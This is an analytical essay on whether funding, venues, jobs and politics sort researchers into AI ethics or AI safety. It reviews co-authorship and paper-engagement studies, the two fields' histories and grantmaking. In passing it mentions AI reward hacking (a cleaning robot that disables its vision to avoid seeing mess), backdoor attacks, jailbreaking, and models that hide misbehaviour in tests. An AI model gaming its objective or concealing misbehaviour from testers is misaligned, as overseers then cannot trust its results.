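# How funding, venues, jobs and politics sorted researchers into AI ethics or AI safety

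## AI ethics, AI safety and the researchers between them

AI ethics and AI safety are research communities that study the harms of artificial intelligence and how to prevent them. People in AI ethics work on harms from systems already in use, such as discrimination, opacity and unaccountable power. People in AI safety work on keeping capable systems reliable and under human control, often to prevent catastrophes. Both communities took their present shape in the 2010s and work on many of the same problems, but their members rarely write papers together. Some researchers do work that would fit in either community. Participants and critics have blamed money, publication venues, hiring and politics for pushing these researchers into one community or the other, but hardly anyone has tested the claim.

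### Two accounts of failure

The two communities differ first in how they explain AI failures. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes safety researchers as tending to trace failures to a misspecified objective, meaning that the formal goal the system maximises differs from the one its designers intended. Ethics researchers tend to trace them to the society and institutions around the system, whose past inequities enter the data and are reproduced on a larger scale. Safety researchers therefore ask how to make the system pursue the intended goal and whether the fix will still hold when the system is more capable, while ethics researchers ask who chose the goal, who is harmed by it and who answers for the result.

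Each field's methods follow from its questions. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,775 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. Only the ethics papers discussed racial disparity, facial recognition or a person's lack of recourse against an automated decision, and only they used participatory methods, in which the people a system affects help to study or design it. Only the safety papers discussed catastrophic risk or backdoor attacks (hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model), and they included nearly all the work on tracing the internal circuits of neural networks. Ethics research draws on law, philosophy and the social sciences as well as computer science, while safety research is based mainly in machine learning, with some philosophy.

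The two literatures still overlapped. Researchers on both sides worried about models that nobody can interpret, faulty benchmarks, weak governance and wrongly specified requirements, and looked for ways to teach human values to machines. For ethics, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected every paper from the field's two main conferences. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference exclusively its own, so they extended an existing collection with work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A paper therefore counted as ethics because of where it appeared, even if a safety group could have written the same thing.

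Some of the distance may come from training rather than community. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers and grouped them by discipline, so as to include people who fit neither the ethics nor the safety label. Of these, 32 were technical, 26 were sociotechnical (studying technology together with its social setting), 25 worked on governance and 10 on normative questions. The technical researchers tended to value studies with human participants less than the others did, and to collaborate across disciplines less often. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference that invites both communities, so their sample probably leaves out the people who most avoid the other side.

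Each community also has a standing complaint about the other, and Roytburg and Miller describe both without judging them. Ethics researchers object that a preoccupation with enormous but improbable risks draws talent, money and attention away from harms that marginalised people already suffer. From an engineering point of view, the objection to ethics is that calls for justice or inclusion are hard to turn into changes in how anyone trains a model. Whether the complaint about money is right depends on whether the donors who fund work on catastrophic risk would otherwise have funded work on discrimination or something other than AI, which could be checked.

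### How each community formed

Modern AI ethics has older roots in the philosophy of technology and in computing ethics, but its research community grew largely out of a workshop. On 12 December 2014, computer scientists and others met in Montreal, alongside the machine-learning conference now known as NeurIPS, to discuss fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning. NeurIPS listed Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas as the organisers. Their abstract, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, presented the meeting as a response to a White House report on big data from that year, which had warned that automated decisions could discriminate even where nobody intended it. The organisers asked what a meaningful formal definition of fairness would be, and whether there were practical ways to test an existing classifier, a program that assigns cases to categories,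 for compliance with a policy. The data scientist Cathy O'Neil attended and wrote on her blog, mathbabe, in *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), that when she left her job in 2011 to study such questions, they had been, as far as she knew, on nobody's agenda.

The workshop ran for over four years, and others started alongside it on topics including recommender systems and language processing. They led to a peer-reviewed conference called FAT*, first held at New York University's law school in February 2018. The asterisk stood for the various endings of the workshops' names. The conference's press release for that first meeting listed 17 papers and 6 tutorials, more than 450 expected attendees, and a programme drawn from computer science, statistics, the social sciences and law. The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, the MacArthur Foundation, Google,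 Facebook Research and the software company H2O.ai funded it. The conference joined the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computing, in 2019 and took the name FAccT after its 2020 meeting.

AI safety began earlier and outside computer science departments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. The institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says Yudkowsky realised within about three years that aligning such a system with humane values would be a problem in its own right. The institute then made that problem its main subject. Campos and Schiff date this change to 2005 in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. MIRI now wants all AI development to stop until someone has solved the problem.

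Its academic counterpart was the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set up to study existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's future. It was founded in 2005 according to its own closing history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), which is a better authority on the date than Campos and Schiff, who give 2003. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought both institutes' ideas to a wide public. Campos and Schiff add that the early field depended on a small circle of private donors, that only a minority of either institute's members had a background in technical AI research, and that effective altruism increasingly influenced the field from the early 2010s. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the most beneficial uses of money and careers, and its members made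 AI risk one of their priorities.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), machine-learning researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, gave AI safety a technical agenda in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They considered superintelligence an unnecessary and often speculative starting point, and focused on accidents, in which a system designed for a certain task produces harmful and unexpected results. They sorted accidents by where the design had gone wrong. The designer may have written down the wrong objective, or the right objective may be impractical to check often. Even with a good objective, the system may do damage while it learns or when it meets conditions unlike those of its training. Their running example was an office-cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and so switches off its own vision.

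"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) placed the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in a "futurist community" that had not focused much on modern machine learning. It listed fairness, privacy and transparency as related problems and predicted a "fruitful intersection" with its own topics. Leading safety researchers at the time thus treated fairness as a related subject and did not oppose it. There is now a similar openness on the ethics side, where ACM FAccT's 2027 call for papers includes sociotechnical approaches to AI safety, though it excludes work on "purely hypothetical concerns".

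### Boundary researchers

A boundary researcher is someone whose work either an ethics venue or a safety venue could publish, and whom funders or employers in either field could reasonably support or hire. The definition is deliberately based on the person's work rather than their loyalties or opinions, because Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas argue in *Views on AI Aren't Binary* that opinions about AI vary far more than a division into two camps suggests.

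In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, written at the AI Now Institute in New York, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared three of the problems from the 2016 agenda with real cases. One was the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. In safety research terms, this looks like a problem of absent supervision, since the operator was looking at a phone. American accident investigators found that Uber's managers could already check on operators after the fact but rarely did, and they attributed the death to an "inadequate safety culture". Another case was an IBM system that gave cancer-treatment advice, on which a Texas hospital spent $62 million over five years. Its developers could not get access to patient records, so they relied on published guidelines and studies instead, and the advice was often too general to use. Raji and Dobbe concluded that the 2016 categories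 describe real problems but focus too much on what the developer controls.

A hypothetical case illustrates the choice. A doctoral student studies a system that a city uses to rank families for welfare support. The city wants to help the families in greatest need, but nobody has a record of need, so the contractor trains the system to predict how much the city spent on similar families in the past. Two families each need 8,000 euros of support a year. Last year one claimed all of it, and the other claimed 4,000 because the forms were in a language it reads badly. If the system predicts spending perfectly, the second family gets half the score of the first and would have to be twice as needy to score the same.

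She can write this up as unfair treatment of claimants. She would then compare the help that different groups receive at equal need, interview families who were low on the list, and ask who chose past spending as the target and how a family can appeal. Or she can write it up as a misspecified objective, the first of the three kinds of error in the 2016 agenda. In this kind of error, maximising the stated goal does harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". That applies here because more records of spending only improve the prediction of spending. She would then test whether the error grows as the system gets better at its task, and whether caseworkers' judgments of need could be a better target.

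She uses the same data and code in both versions but does different things next. Some safety readers would also think the case minor. Amodei and colleagues considered systems that only make recommendations to people usually less able to do harm than systems that act directly. An ethics reviewer might find the mathematics sound but ask why she had not spoken to a single claimant. In a real study of similar material, Alexandra Chouldechova and three co-authors analyzed the fairness of a risk-prediction tool for child-maltreatment calls in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The study won one of the two best-paper awards at the first FAT* conference.

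### Selection, inducement and labelling

Political scientists use "sorting" to mean that people's opinions become divided into mutually exclusive groups. For boundary researchers, the word is used more narrowly to mean any process that leaves them identified with only one community, whether or not their opinions change. This can happen in three ways, each of which requires different evidence.

Selection is sorting in which a funder, venue or employer picks people who already fit. Suppose the student had always thought of her welfare system as a misspecified objective, and a safety funder gave her a fellowship for that reason. Her earlier work would show this, as would a comparison with the applicants the funder rejected. If the funder only selects, removing its money changes who has a salary but not what anyone believes. Selection can still have a large effect on the field because people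 without a salary leave. After ten years, the field may lean heavily one way even though none of its members have changed their minds.

Inducement is sorting in which people change their topic, wording or collaborators to gain a reward. Here the student had planned the paper on unfair treatment, saw a call for proposals on misspecified objectives, and rewrote her chapter. Detecting inducement requires dated texts by the same person, such as drafts, talks and grant applications, from before and after they learned of the reward. Economists often estimate the effect of a grant by comparing applicants who narrowly won with applicants who narrowly lost, but that method would miss much of the inducement because both groups had already reworded their proposals to suit the call. Keyword counts can have the opposite problem. If the student changes her vocabulary but keeps her experiments, they will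 show a move from one field to the other even though her research has hardly changed. If the money went away, some people would presumably drift back, although new skills and co-authors might keep others where they are.

Labelling is a form of sorting in which other people assign a researcher to a community, whatever she says about herself. For example, someone might see the student's name on a safety fellowship and stop inviting her to fairness workshops, even though her chapter hasn't changed. Evidence of labelling is a mismatch between how others describe her in reviews, invitations or press coverage and what she publishes and says about herself. Ending the fellowship would do little to remove the label, because her reputation would last longer than the grant.

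Each of these processes would produce the same list of grant recipients, so the list cannot show which one occurred. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left the question aside because, they wrote, a systematic assessment of institutions and incentives needs anthropological and sociological fieldwork, which lay outside their method. The processes can also combine. If the student's colleagues already call her a safety person, she may apply only to safety funders, whose records will then show that they picked someone who fitted.

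## Measurements of the separation between the two communities

Two studies have measured how far apart AI ethics and AI safety are. Roytburg and Miller looked at who writes papers with whom, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at how papers in each field treat the other. Both studies found a wide gap, but each study's headline number makes the gap look wider than the rest of its data do. Neither study tested what causes the gap.

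### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers that appeared at twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025. Nine cover machine learning or language processing in general, and the other three specialise in AI ethics, fairness or security. They searched these papers for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking" and "jailbreaking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "disparate impact" and "facial recognition". On 225 hand-labelled papers, the search had a false-positive rate of 41% for safety and 56% for ethics, so they used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify each paper's main topic from its title and abstract. This cut the collection from 11,831 papers to 6,442. Two people checked 120 of the model's classifications, and each agreed with them over 90% of the time.

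The keywords also determined each paper's community. A paper was labelled safety if all its matching terms came from the safety list, ethics if they all came from the ethics list, and mixed if it had terms from both. This gave 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. Authors were labelled the same way, using the terms in all their papers, so a researcher with ten papers on jailbreaking and an eleventh that mentions "hate speech" counts as mixed.

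Roytburg and Miller then drew a network linking people who had written a paper together, keeping only the 4,564 authors, out of 20,690, with at least two papers. They measured its homophily, the share of links that join people of the same kind. Homophily would be 100% if safety and ethics researchers never wrote together, and about 50% if they chose co-authors without regard to community and the two groups were about the same size. It was 83.1%, which Roytburg and Miller took to mean that more than four in five collaborations stay within one community. They also reported that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' collaborations were with other ethics researchers.

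These three percentages are enough to work out what the researchers counted. If 73.5% of safety researchers' ties stay inside safety, there are 0.735 / 0.265 = 2.774 ties within safety for every tie between safety and ethics. The same calculation for ethics gives 0.682 / 0.318 = 2.145. Together, that makes 4.919 ties within a community out of 5.919 in total, or 83.1%. Safety researchers hold about 55.3% of the ends of these ties and ethics researchers 44.7%, so if everyone chose partners without regard to community, about 51% of ties (0.553² + 0.447²) would be within a community. Ties between the two communities are therefore about a third as common as they would be by chance.

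The calculation works only if every tie that leaves one community goes to the other. This excludes mixed authors as a third group, although they make up 2,328 of the 4,564 authors in the network (51%). If ties to mixed authors had counted as leaving a community, the overall figure would almost certainly be lower than the other two percentages imply. The same calculation also reproduces, within rounding, the homophily figures that Roytburg and Miller give after removing the 100, 200, 300 and 400 best-connected authors.

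The paper does not explain how it counted the ties of mixed authors. It describes the 83.1% as collaborations between people "exclusively focused" on one field, which suggests that the calculation omitted those ties. The numbers would fit equally well if each mixed author was assigned to the side that supplied more of their keywords, in which case many of the ties "within" a community involve people who work in both. If mixed authors were left out, the figure covers a minority of the network, since about three in four ties would involve at least one of them if ties were spread evenly over authors. Either way, the 83.1% does not support the claim that four in five collaborations are between specialists in a single field.

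Among people with only one paper, 9% are mixed authors, about the same as the share of papers that are mixed. Among people with two or more, 51% are. If papers were assigned at random from the collection, about 59% of people with two papers would be mixed, and the share would be higher for those with three or four. Researchers therefore keep to one vocabulary more than they would by chance, but about half of those who publish repeatedly have used both. Some of this mixing must be trivial, since it takes little to be classed as mixed. The result still fits the argument by Bristow and colleagues that a simple binary is a poor model of the discussion about AI.

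Roytburg and Miller also built a network of papers, linking any two that shared an author. Homophily in this network was 71.2% overall but only 46.5% for safety papers, so more than half of the safety papers' links were to ethics papers. Each of those links comes from someone who has written both kinds of paper. Prolific authors create many links, and when Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 most connected papers, the safety figure rose to 62.0%.

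They attribute the lower figure for papers to a small number of "bridge" authors, who write one paper with safety researchers and another with ethics researchers. Their scoring counts such authors as mixed, so if the 83.1% excludes mixed authors, it excludes the people they credit with connecting the two literatures.

### Chains of co-authors

Researchers who have never written together may still be linked through a chain of co-authors. Roytburg and Miller found the shortest chain between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher, and counted how many ran through the best-connected authors. The top 1% of authors, about 46 people, were on 58.0% of these chains, and the top 5% were on 88.1%. (The abstract gives the second figure for 5% of papers, but the results are for authors.) They concluded that contact between the fields depends on a few individuals and would be very fragile without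 them.

Roytburg and Miller used two randomised comparisons to test whether this concentration is specific to ethics and safety. In the first, they kept the network as it was and shuffled the safety and ethics labels a thousand times. The top 1% of authors were still on 52.9% of the chains, compared with 58.0% under the real labels. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the shape of the network, in which a few very prolific people connect everyone, whatever communities they belong to. The remaining five percentage points are statistically significant but small. In the second, they kept each author's number of co-authors but randomised who those co-authors were. The top 1% were then on 38.3% of the chains, which shows that AI research in general runs through hubs more than its numbers of co-authors would require.

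A much smaller study of AI safety alone found a similar pattern. *What holds AI safety together*, by a group of social science doctoral students, mapped the co-authorship network of 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025 and found that a small group of researchers with several affiliations held it together. The result is provisional, as the students published it with a request for help in checking the data.

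The evidence for fragility is weaker still. When Roytburg and Miller removed the best-connected authors in batches, the links between the fields fell away more slowly than in the random networks, although they wrote that the links fell away far faster. After they removed 200 authors, the share of chains running through the top 5% of authors fell from 88.1% to 50.8%. It fell further in both random networks, from 86.4% to 47.5% with shuffled labels and from 77.0% to 18.3% with rewired ties. The share for the top 1% dropped to zero once 100 authors were gone, but it did so in both random networks as well.

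Another test asked what fraction of all pairs of authors a chain of a given length can connect.

| Longest chain allowed | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 steps | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 steps | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Five steps or fewer connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random. This is probably the study's best evidence that the two groups are separate, because the comparison accounts for the shape of the network. But two ethics researchers are even less likely to be within five steps of each other than an ethics researcher and a safety researcher are. At seven steps, the difference between mixed pairs and the average for same-community pairs is no longer statistically significant. The table mainly shows a well-connected safety community and a loosely connected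 ethics community. Ethics research draws on law and philosophy, where people often write alone and publish in journals, which the collection does not include.

Roytburg and Miller also excluded preprints, because they are not peer reviewed and many would be counted twice, once as a preprint and once as a conference paper. Safety researchers publish much of their newest work as preprints and blog posts, so a collection of conference papers probably captures the safety researchers closest to the academic mainstream. Those researchers may also be the most likely to meet someone from ethics.

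### How papers treat the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh asked whether the 3,555 papers in their collection took any notice of the other field. They distinguished four modes of engagement. In radical confrontation, people try to discredit the other side. In disengagement, they ignore it. In compartmentalised coexistence, both sets of concerns appear together, for example at the same conference or in the same report, but nobody addresses the tensions between them. In critical bridging, people set out where the fields disagree and still look for work they can do jointly.

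A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales, engagement and integration, to place it in one of the modes. Engagement is how directly the paper deals with the other field's positions. A paper scores 1 if it never addresses the other field, 2 if it names the field in passing, 3 if the other field's positions are a major thread, and 4 if they are the central topic. Integration is how far the paper joins the concerns of both fields. A paper scores 1 if it stays inside one field's framing, 2 if it uses topics or techniques from both without connecting them as concerns, 3 if it argues explicitly that the concerns are connected, and 4 if it builds a framework that serves both. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high. The scales have an even number of points so that the model could not choose a middle score when it was unsure.

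| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 95.97% | 94.81% | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 1.36% | 2.71% | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.19% | 2.14% | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.48% | 0.34% | 32 |

Overall, 95.4% of the papers were disengaged. Nineteen papers had no full text online and are not in the table. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage with the tensions between the fields, but they counted a paper as disengaged if it did not discuss the other field. A paper on making image classifiers robust to noise has no particular reason to discuss AI ethics, and a paper on bias in hiring software has no particular reason to discuss loss of control. The scoring model was also instructed not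 to count the use of the other field's methods or topics as engagement. Both versions of the paper by the doctoral student with the welfare-ranking system would therefore count as disengaged unless she discussed the other field by name.

The two fields' topics overlap more than one would expect from the 95.4% figure. One of the two researchers separately labelled every paper with the risks and remedies it addressed, using categories drawn up for ethics and for safety. Even among the disengaged papers, 17% of the categories assigned to ethics papers came from the safety list, and 28% of those assigned to safety papers came from the ethics list. The researchers also used a language model to convert titles and abstracts into numbers that could be compared. The average similarity between the two fields has risen over the years, mainly because safety papers have come to resemble ethics papers.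 Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that recent increases may be due to AI tools making researchers' prose more alike.

Of the ethics papers, 75% never mentioned safety, and 60% of the safety papers never mentioned ethics. Most of the rest mentioned the other field only in passing. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational, while safety papers were about twice as likely to fall under coexistence or bridging. All three differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but the counts were small, with about 26 confrontational papers from ethics and 6 from safety.

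Part of this difference may come from where people in each field publish their criticism. The ethics conferences accept essays and critiques. Safety researchers who think little of AI ethics can say so on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, where much of their field's discussion takes place. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their collection excludes these forums, so a count of formal papers could make the safety side look more polite than it is.

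The scores also depend on how the collection divides the papers, since everything from the two main ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES, counts as ethics. If a safety researcher discusses alignment at AIES, the model may classify the result as an ethics paper engaging with the other field. The method also can't identify researchers who work across the boundary, because it classifies papers, not people, and assigns each paper to one field. For instance, Inioluwa Deborah Raji was first author of a 2022 paper, listed among the examples of confrontation, that argues that worries about losing control of AI assume that systems work, when many deployed ones do not. She also wrote a constructive paper with Dobbe that revisited the 2016 safety agenda.

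OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored each paper after reading its full text. To check its scores, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves: all 172 that the model had first put in one of the three rarer modes, and 100 disengaged ones picked at random. They measured their agreement with the model using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two scorers agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever the scores differed and changed their own scores if the reasons persuaded them. Kappa then rose to 0.68 for engagement and 0.62 for integration.

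The earlier figures are the better guide to how well the model works unaided, because the later ones measure its agreement with people who had just read its arguments. On that basis, the 95.4% is fairly reliable, since no plausible error rate would make most of these papers engaged. The split of the remaining 163 papers into 72, 59 and 32 is much less certain. If one in a hundred of the papers the model labeled disengaged was mislabeled, about 34 more papers would belong in the rarer modes, which is more than the 32 it labeled confrontational.

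The papers that did engage were concentrated on a few topics. About 31% of bridging papers and 31% of confrontational papers dealt with moral reasoning and human values, compared with about 10% of disengaged papers. Bridging papers typically used a safety method, such as training a model on human preferences, to work on whose values a system should follow. Confrontational papers questioned whether anyone could combine conflicting values into a single target. None of the 59 bridging papers addressed robustness to attacks, compared with about a fifth of disengaged papers. Boundary researchers who work on values are therefore more likely to engage with the other field than those who work on topics such as fairness when data change, even though both fields study that too.

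### Disagreement as a rival explanation

If researchers in the two fields disagree about what matters, they will write separately and ignore each other's papers even if funders, conferences and employers treat them alike. Roytburg and Miller propose that two disagreements underlie the gap they measured. They call them the distraction argument, which ethics researchers make against safety, and the scoping argument, which engineers make against ethics.

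According to the distraction argument, work on improbable catastrophes takes resources from people whom deployed systems already harm. Roytburg and Miller call the result "deferred justice", because those people have to wait until somebody has dealt with a speculative threat. Someone who accepts the argument has good reason to turn down joint papers with safety researchers, because her name would lend support to a priority she thinks harmful.

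Some argue that concern about one kind of AI harm does not reduce concern about another, and may even increase it. The post *More evidence x risk amplifies action against current AI* reports a survey of 82 people in which concern about AI safety and concern about AI bias were positively correlated (0.28). Respondents asked to think about safety first were no less concerned about bias, no less supportive of policies against it and no less willing to fund research on it. The same was true of safety when respondents were asked to think about bias first. The post also suggests that an open letter warning of existential risk may have sped up the EU's AI Act by prompting members of the European Parliament to write their own letter, even though they doubted the first letter's warnings about extinction. AI Safety Fundamentals' *Are AI safety and AI ethics memtic rivals* makes a similar case using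 a survey of students. The two descriptions are similar enough that they may refer to the same survey.

This evidence is thin and covers only part of the argument. The reply is stronger on public opinion than on funding or careers, because people can care about two problems at once more easily than a foundation can fund both from a limited budget or a doctoral student can write a thesis on each. The other disputed premise is that catastrophe is improbable, which measurements of co-authorship cannot settle. A safety researcher who puts the chance at 10% does not think she is neglecting real harms for speculative ones, and even someone who puts it much lower may think the number of lives at stake makes up for the low probability.

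The scoping argument is that calls for justice or inclusion are too vague for an engineer to know what to change in a model. If most ethics papers are like that, safety researchers have a practical reason not to read or write them.

Much AI ethics research is practical. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics researchers have produced mathematical measures of fairness, methods for detecting bias and standard documents that describe a dataset or model for its users. Fairness metrics were among the most common remedies in the entire collection, with 370 labels. The complaint that ethics work is impractical has some truth, and ethics researchers have made it themselves. The list of ethics risks includes moral frameworks that nobody can act on, a label that appears 60 times. The complaint also overlooks remedies other than changing the model. A different training objective, for example, would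 not have made Uber's managers check on their test drivers.

The written record contains less open disagreement than these arguments suggest. For the 163 papers that engaged with the other field or integrated its concerns, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a second model, GPT-6.1 Sol, record each paper's position on the risks and remedies it discussed. Of the 1,254 positions, 71% were endorsements, 26% were qualified support, and only 1.4% disputed the risk or remedy. Nobody checked these records against human judgment. They also exclude the thousands of papers that ignored the other field. Some researchers may have ignored it because they disagreed so completely that they saw no point in arguing, and these data can't distinguish that from indifference.

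### Why neither study identifies a cause

Roytburg and Miller offer two explanations for the gap but test neither. They first attribute it to the distraction and scoping arguments, which are intellectual disagreements, but later conclude that the barriers are "more social and institutional than they are intellectual" and that separate conferences, funding streams and departments sustain the divide. Their data do not cover grants, where authors work or what they believe. One of their remedies is joint venues, such as the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which published their paper in July 2026. Joint venues would help much more if separate venues keep people apart than if people go to separate venues because they disagree.

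Several other causes would produce the same 83.1% homophily. People mostly write papers with colleagues and supervisors, so communities concentrated in different departments will have high homophily even if nobody cares about the divide. Selection, inducement and labelling would each produce it too, and counting co-authorship ties cannot distinguish between these causes.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh write that private funding, lobbying and geopolitical interests may be the main drivers of radical confrontation, but that these are outside the scope of their study. They also leave open whether some of the tension comes from the different disciplines the two fields draw on rather than from a dispute about values.

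Timing would help to tell the explanations apart. Both studies pool several years of papers in their main results, so neither shows whether the gap widened after a large new grant programme or narrowed when a joint conference opened. They also do not follow individual researchers, which a test of inducement would require. A test of disagreement would require knowing what researchers thought about catastrophic risk before they chose their collaborators, for example from a survey they answered as students. Publication histories are easier to obtain. Roytburg and Miller have released their code and filtered data, so someone could match their list of authors against public grant records and check whether recipients' keywords and co-authors changed after they received the money.

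## Grants for reducing catastrophic risk

Most records of grants to AI safety researchers come from one organisation, Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025. It investigates possible grants and recommends them to donors, who pay for them. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, a foundation that Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz started in 2011. Good Ventures still pays for most of the grants.

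### How the money grew

Large donations for AI safety began in 2015. That January, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a volunteer-run organisation concerned with existential risks, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*, Elon Musk then announced a $10 million donation to FLI for research to keep AI beneficial, and FLI invited proposals for about $6 million of it. Communications of the ACM reported that applicants could come from law, ethics, economics and public policy as well as computer science, provided their research aimed to make AI "more robust and/or beneficial" rather than more capable. Either version of the doctoral student's paper on the welfare-ranking system could have met that condition.

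FLI received almost 300 proposals and chose 37 teams, about one in eight. Its co-founder Max Tegmark, an MIT professor, announced in *And the winners are…* (2015) that the teams would share about $7 million from Musk and Open Philanthropy over three years. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 through a grant that Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction* dates to August 2015.

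Open Philanthropy set up its own AI programme the next year, under Holden Karnofsky. Campos and Schiff put the total of its grants for reducing extreme AI risks at $330 million by 2023. The money paid for fellowships, conferences, academic research and independent researchers, and supported MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute.

For most of 2022, the field seemed to have a second funder of comparable size. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and his colleagues opened the FTX Future Fund that February, with AI among its main subjects. In November the exchange went bankrupt and the fund's staff resigned, leaving some promised grants unpaid. Campos and Schiff cite the scandal as evidence that a movement takes a risk when it depends on a few wealthy donors.

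Coefficient's own spending has since grown quickly. Its president, Emily Oehlsen, reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing people into the field and training them) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. One $160 million grant, to a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, was nearly half of everything Open Philanthropy had given to the field by 2023.

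A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI safety funder bulletin*, compares Coefficient with other philanthropic funders. Its figures add up to roughly $550 million in 2025, of which Coefficient gave about $400 million, or nearly three-quarters. In 2026, Coefficient is expected to give $1 billion of about $1.8 billion, a little over half. The compiler calls many of the numbers best guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. The figures also leave out spending by governments and AI companies. Coefficient's share is probably falling, mainly because other funders are growing even faster from a small base.

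### How a funder chooses a cause

Effective altruists commonly compare causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem. Tractability is how much of the problem a given percentage increase in funding would solve. Neglectedness is how little money the problem already gets, which matters because an extra million dollars is a larger percentage increase for a small field than for a large one. Multiplying the three gives an estimate of how much good an extra dollar would do.

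In a hypothetical example, a funder has $1 million to spend on one of two problems that it considers equally important and equally tractable.

| | Discrimination by welfare systems | Models that hide misbehaviour in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Value of solving the whole problem | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share solved by 1% more funding | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Present funding per year | $40 million | $4 million |
| Increase from an extra $1 million | 2.5% | 25% |
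| Share solved by the extra $1 million | 0.25% | 2.5% |
| Value of the extra $1 million | 2.5 | 25 |

The funder cares equally about discrimination and hidden misbehaviour, but it would do ten times as much good by spending the money on hidden misbehaviour. Work on discrimination would have to be ten times as important or ten times as tractable to match that. A funder can therefore pass over fairness research because others already pay for it, without being hostile to it.

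This explanation is complete only if the funder considers the two problems about equally important. A funder who thinks hidden misbehaviour could lead to human extinction would put a far larger number in the first row of the table, and would then prefer to fund work on that problem even if both fields had the same budget. Ethics researchers who make the distraction argument object to that number, so telling them that their field already has other funders does not answer their objection.

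No one can settle the disagreement by looking at results, either. Campos and Schiff point out that extinction can happen only once, so funders have no past cases to learn from and must rely on indirect signs of progress. The signs they accept depend on their existing views about where the danger lies.

In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger writes that for years he worked on global health and doubted that AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. He changed his mind as AI kept improving faster than he had expected. He also writes that Coefficient has historically tried to equalise marginal returns, moving money towards areas where an extra dollar does more good until it does about the same amount of good in every area.

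Neglectedness should count for less as the field receives more money. When Open Philanthropy started, very few philanthropists took AI risk seriously, so even a small grant was a large increase in funding. That is no longer true now that one funder expects to commit $1 billion in a year. Coefficient Giving maintains that funding still falls well short of the opportunities in all its areas. But that argument is about how much good work remains unfunded, and it could be just as true of fairness research.

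Neglectedness also depends on how the funder classifies a project. In the invented example, the doctoral student's thesis is worth 2.5 units per million dollars as research on discrimination. If the funder classifies it as research on misspecified objectives, and that field is as small as the one on hidden misbehaviour, the same thesis is worth 25. She therefore has a reason to describe it differently, even if nobody asks her to. A careful grantmaker would look at who else might fund the thesis rather than at the field's budget.

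### Counterfactual impact

The counterfactual impact of a grant is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. Campos and Schiff give the example of a researcher, Alice, who gets a grant for research that ten other teams are also pursuing. If another team would soon have found what she found, the grant achieved much less than her results suggest.

A second invented example applies this to choosing between proposals. Suppose the student's thesis is worth 100 units and has a 70% chance of being funded by another foundation. A safety funder that pays for it adds an expected 30 units. A weaker proposal is worth 50 units but has only a 10% chance of funding elsewhere, so paying for it adds an expected 45 units, and the safety funder should choose it instead.

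The calculation leaves out what the other foundation does with the money it saves. If it would fund another fairness project worth 80 units, supporting the student adds a further 0.7 × 80 = 56 units, for a total of 86, and she should get the grant. The safety funder can ignore this only if it places little value on what the other foundation would fund next. The simpler calculation is especially likely to hurt boundary researchers, because two kinds of funder could plausibly pay them and each may assume that the other will.

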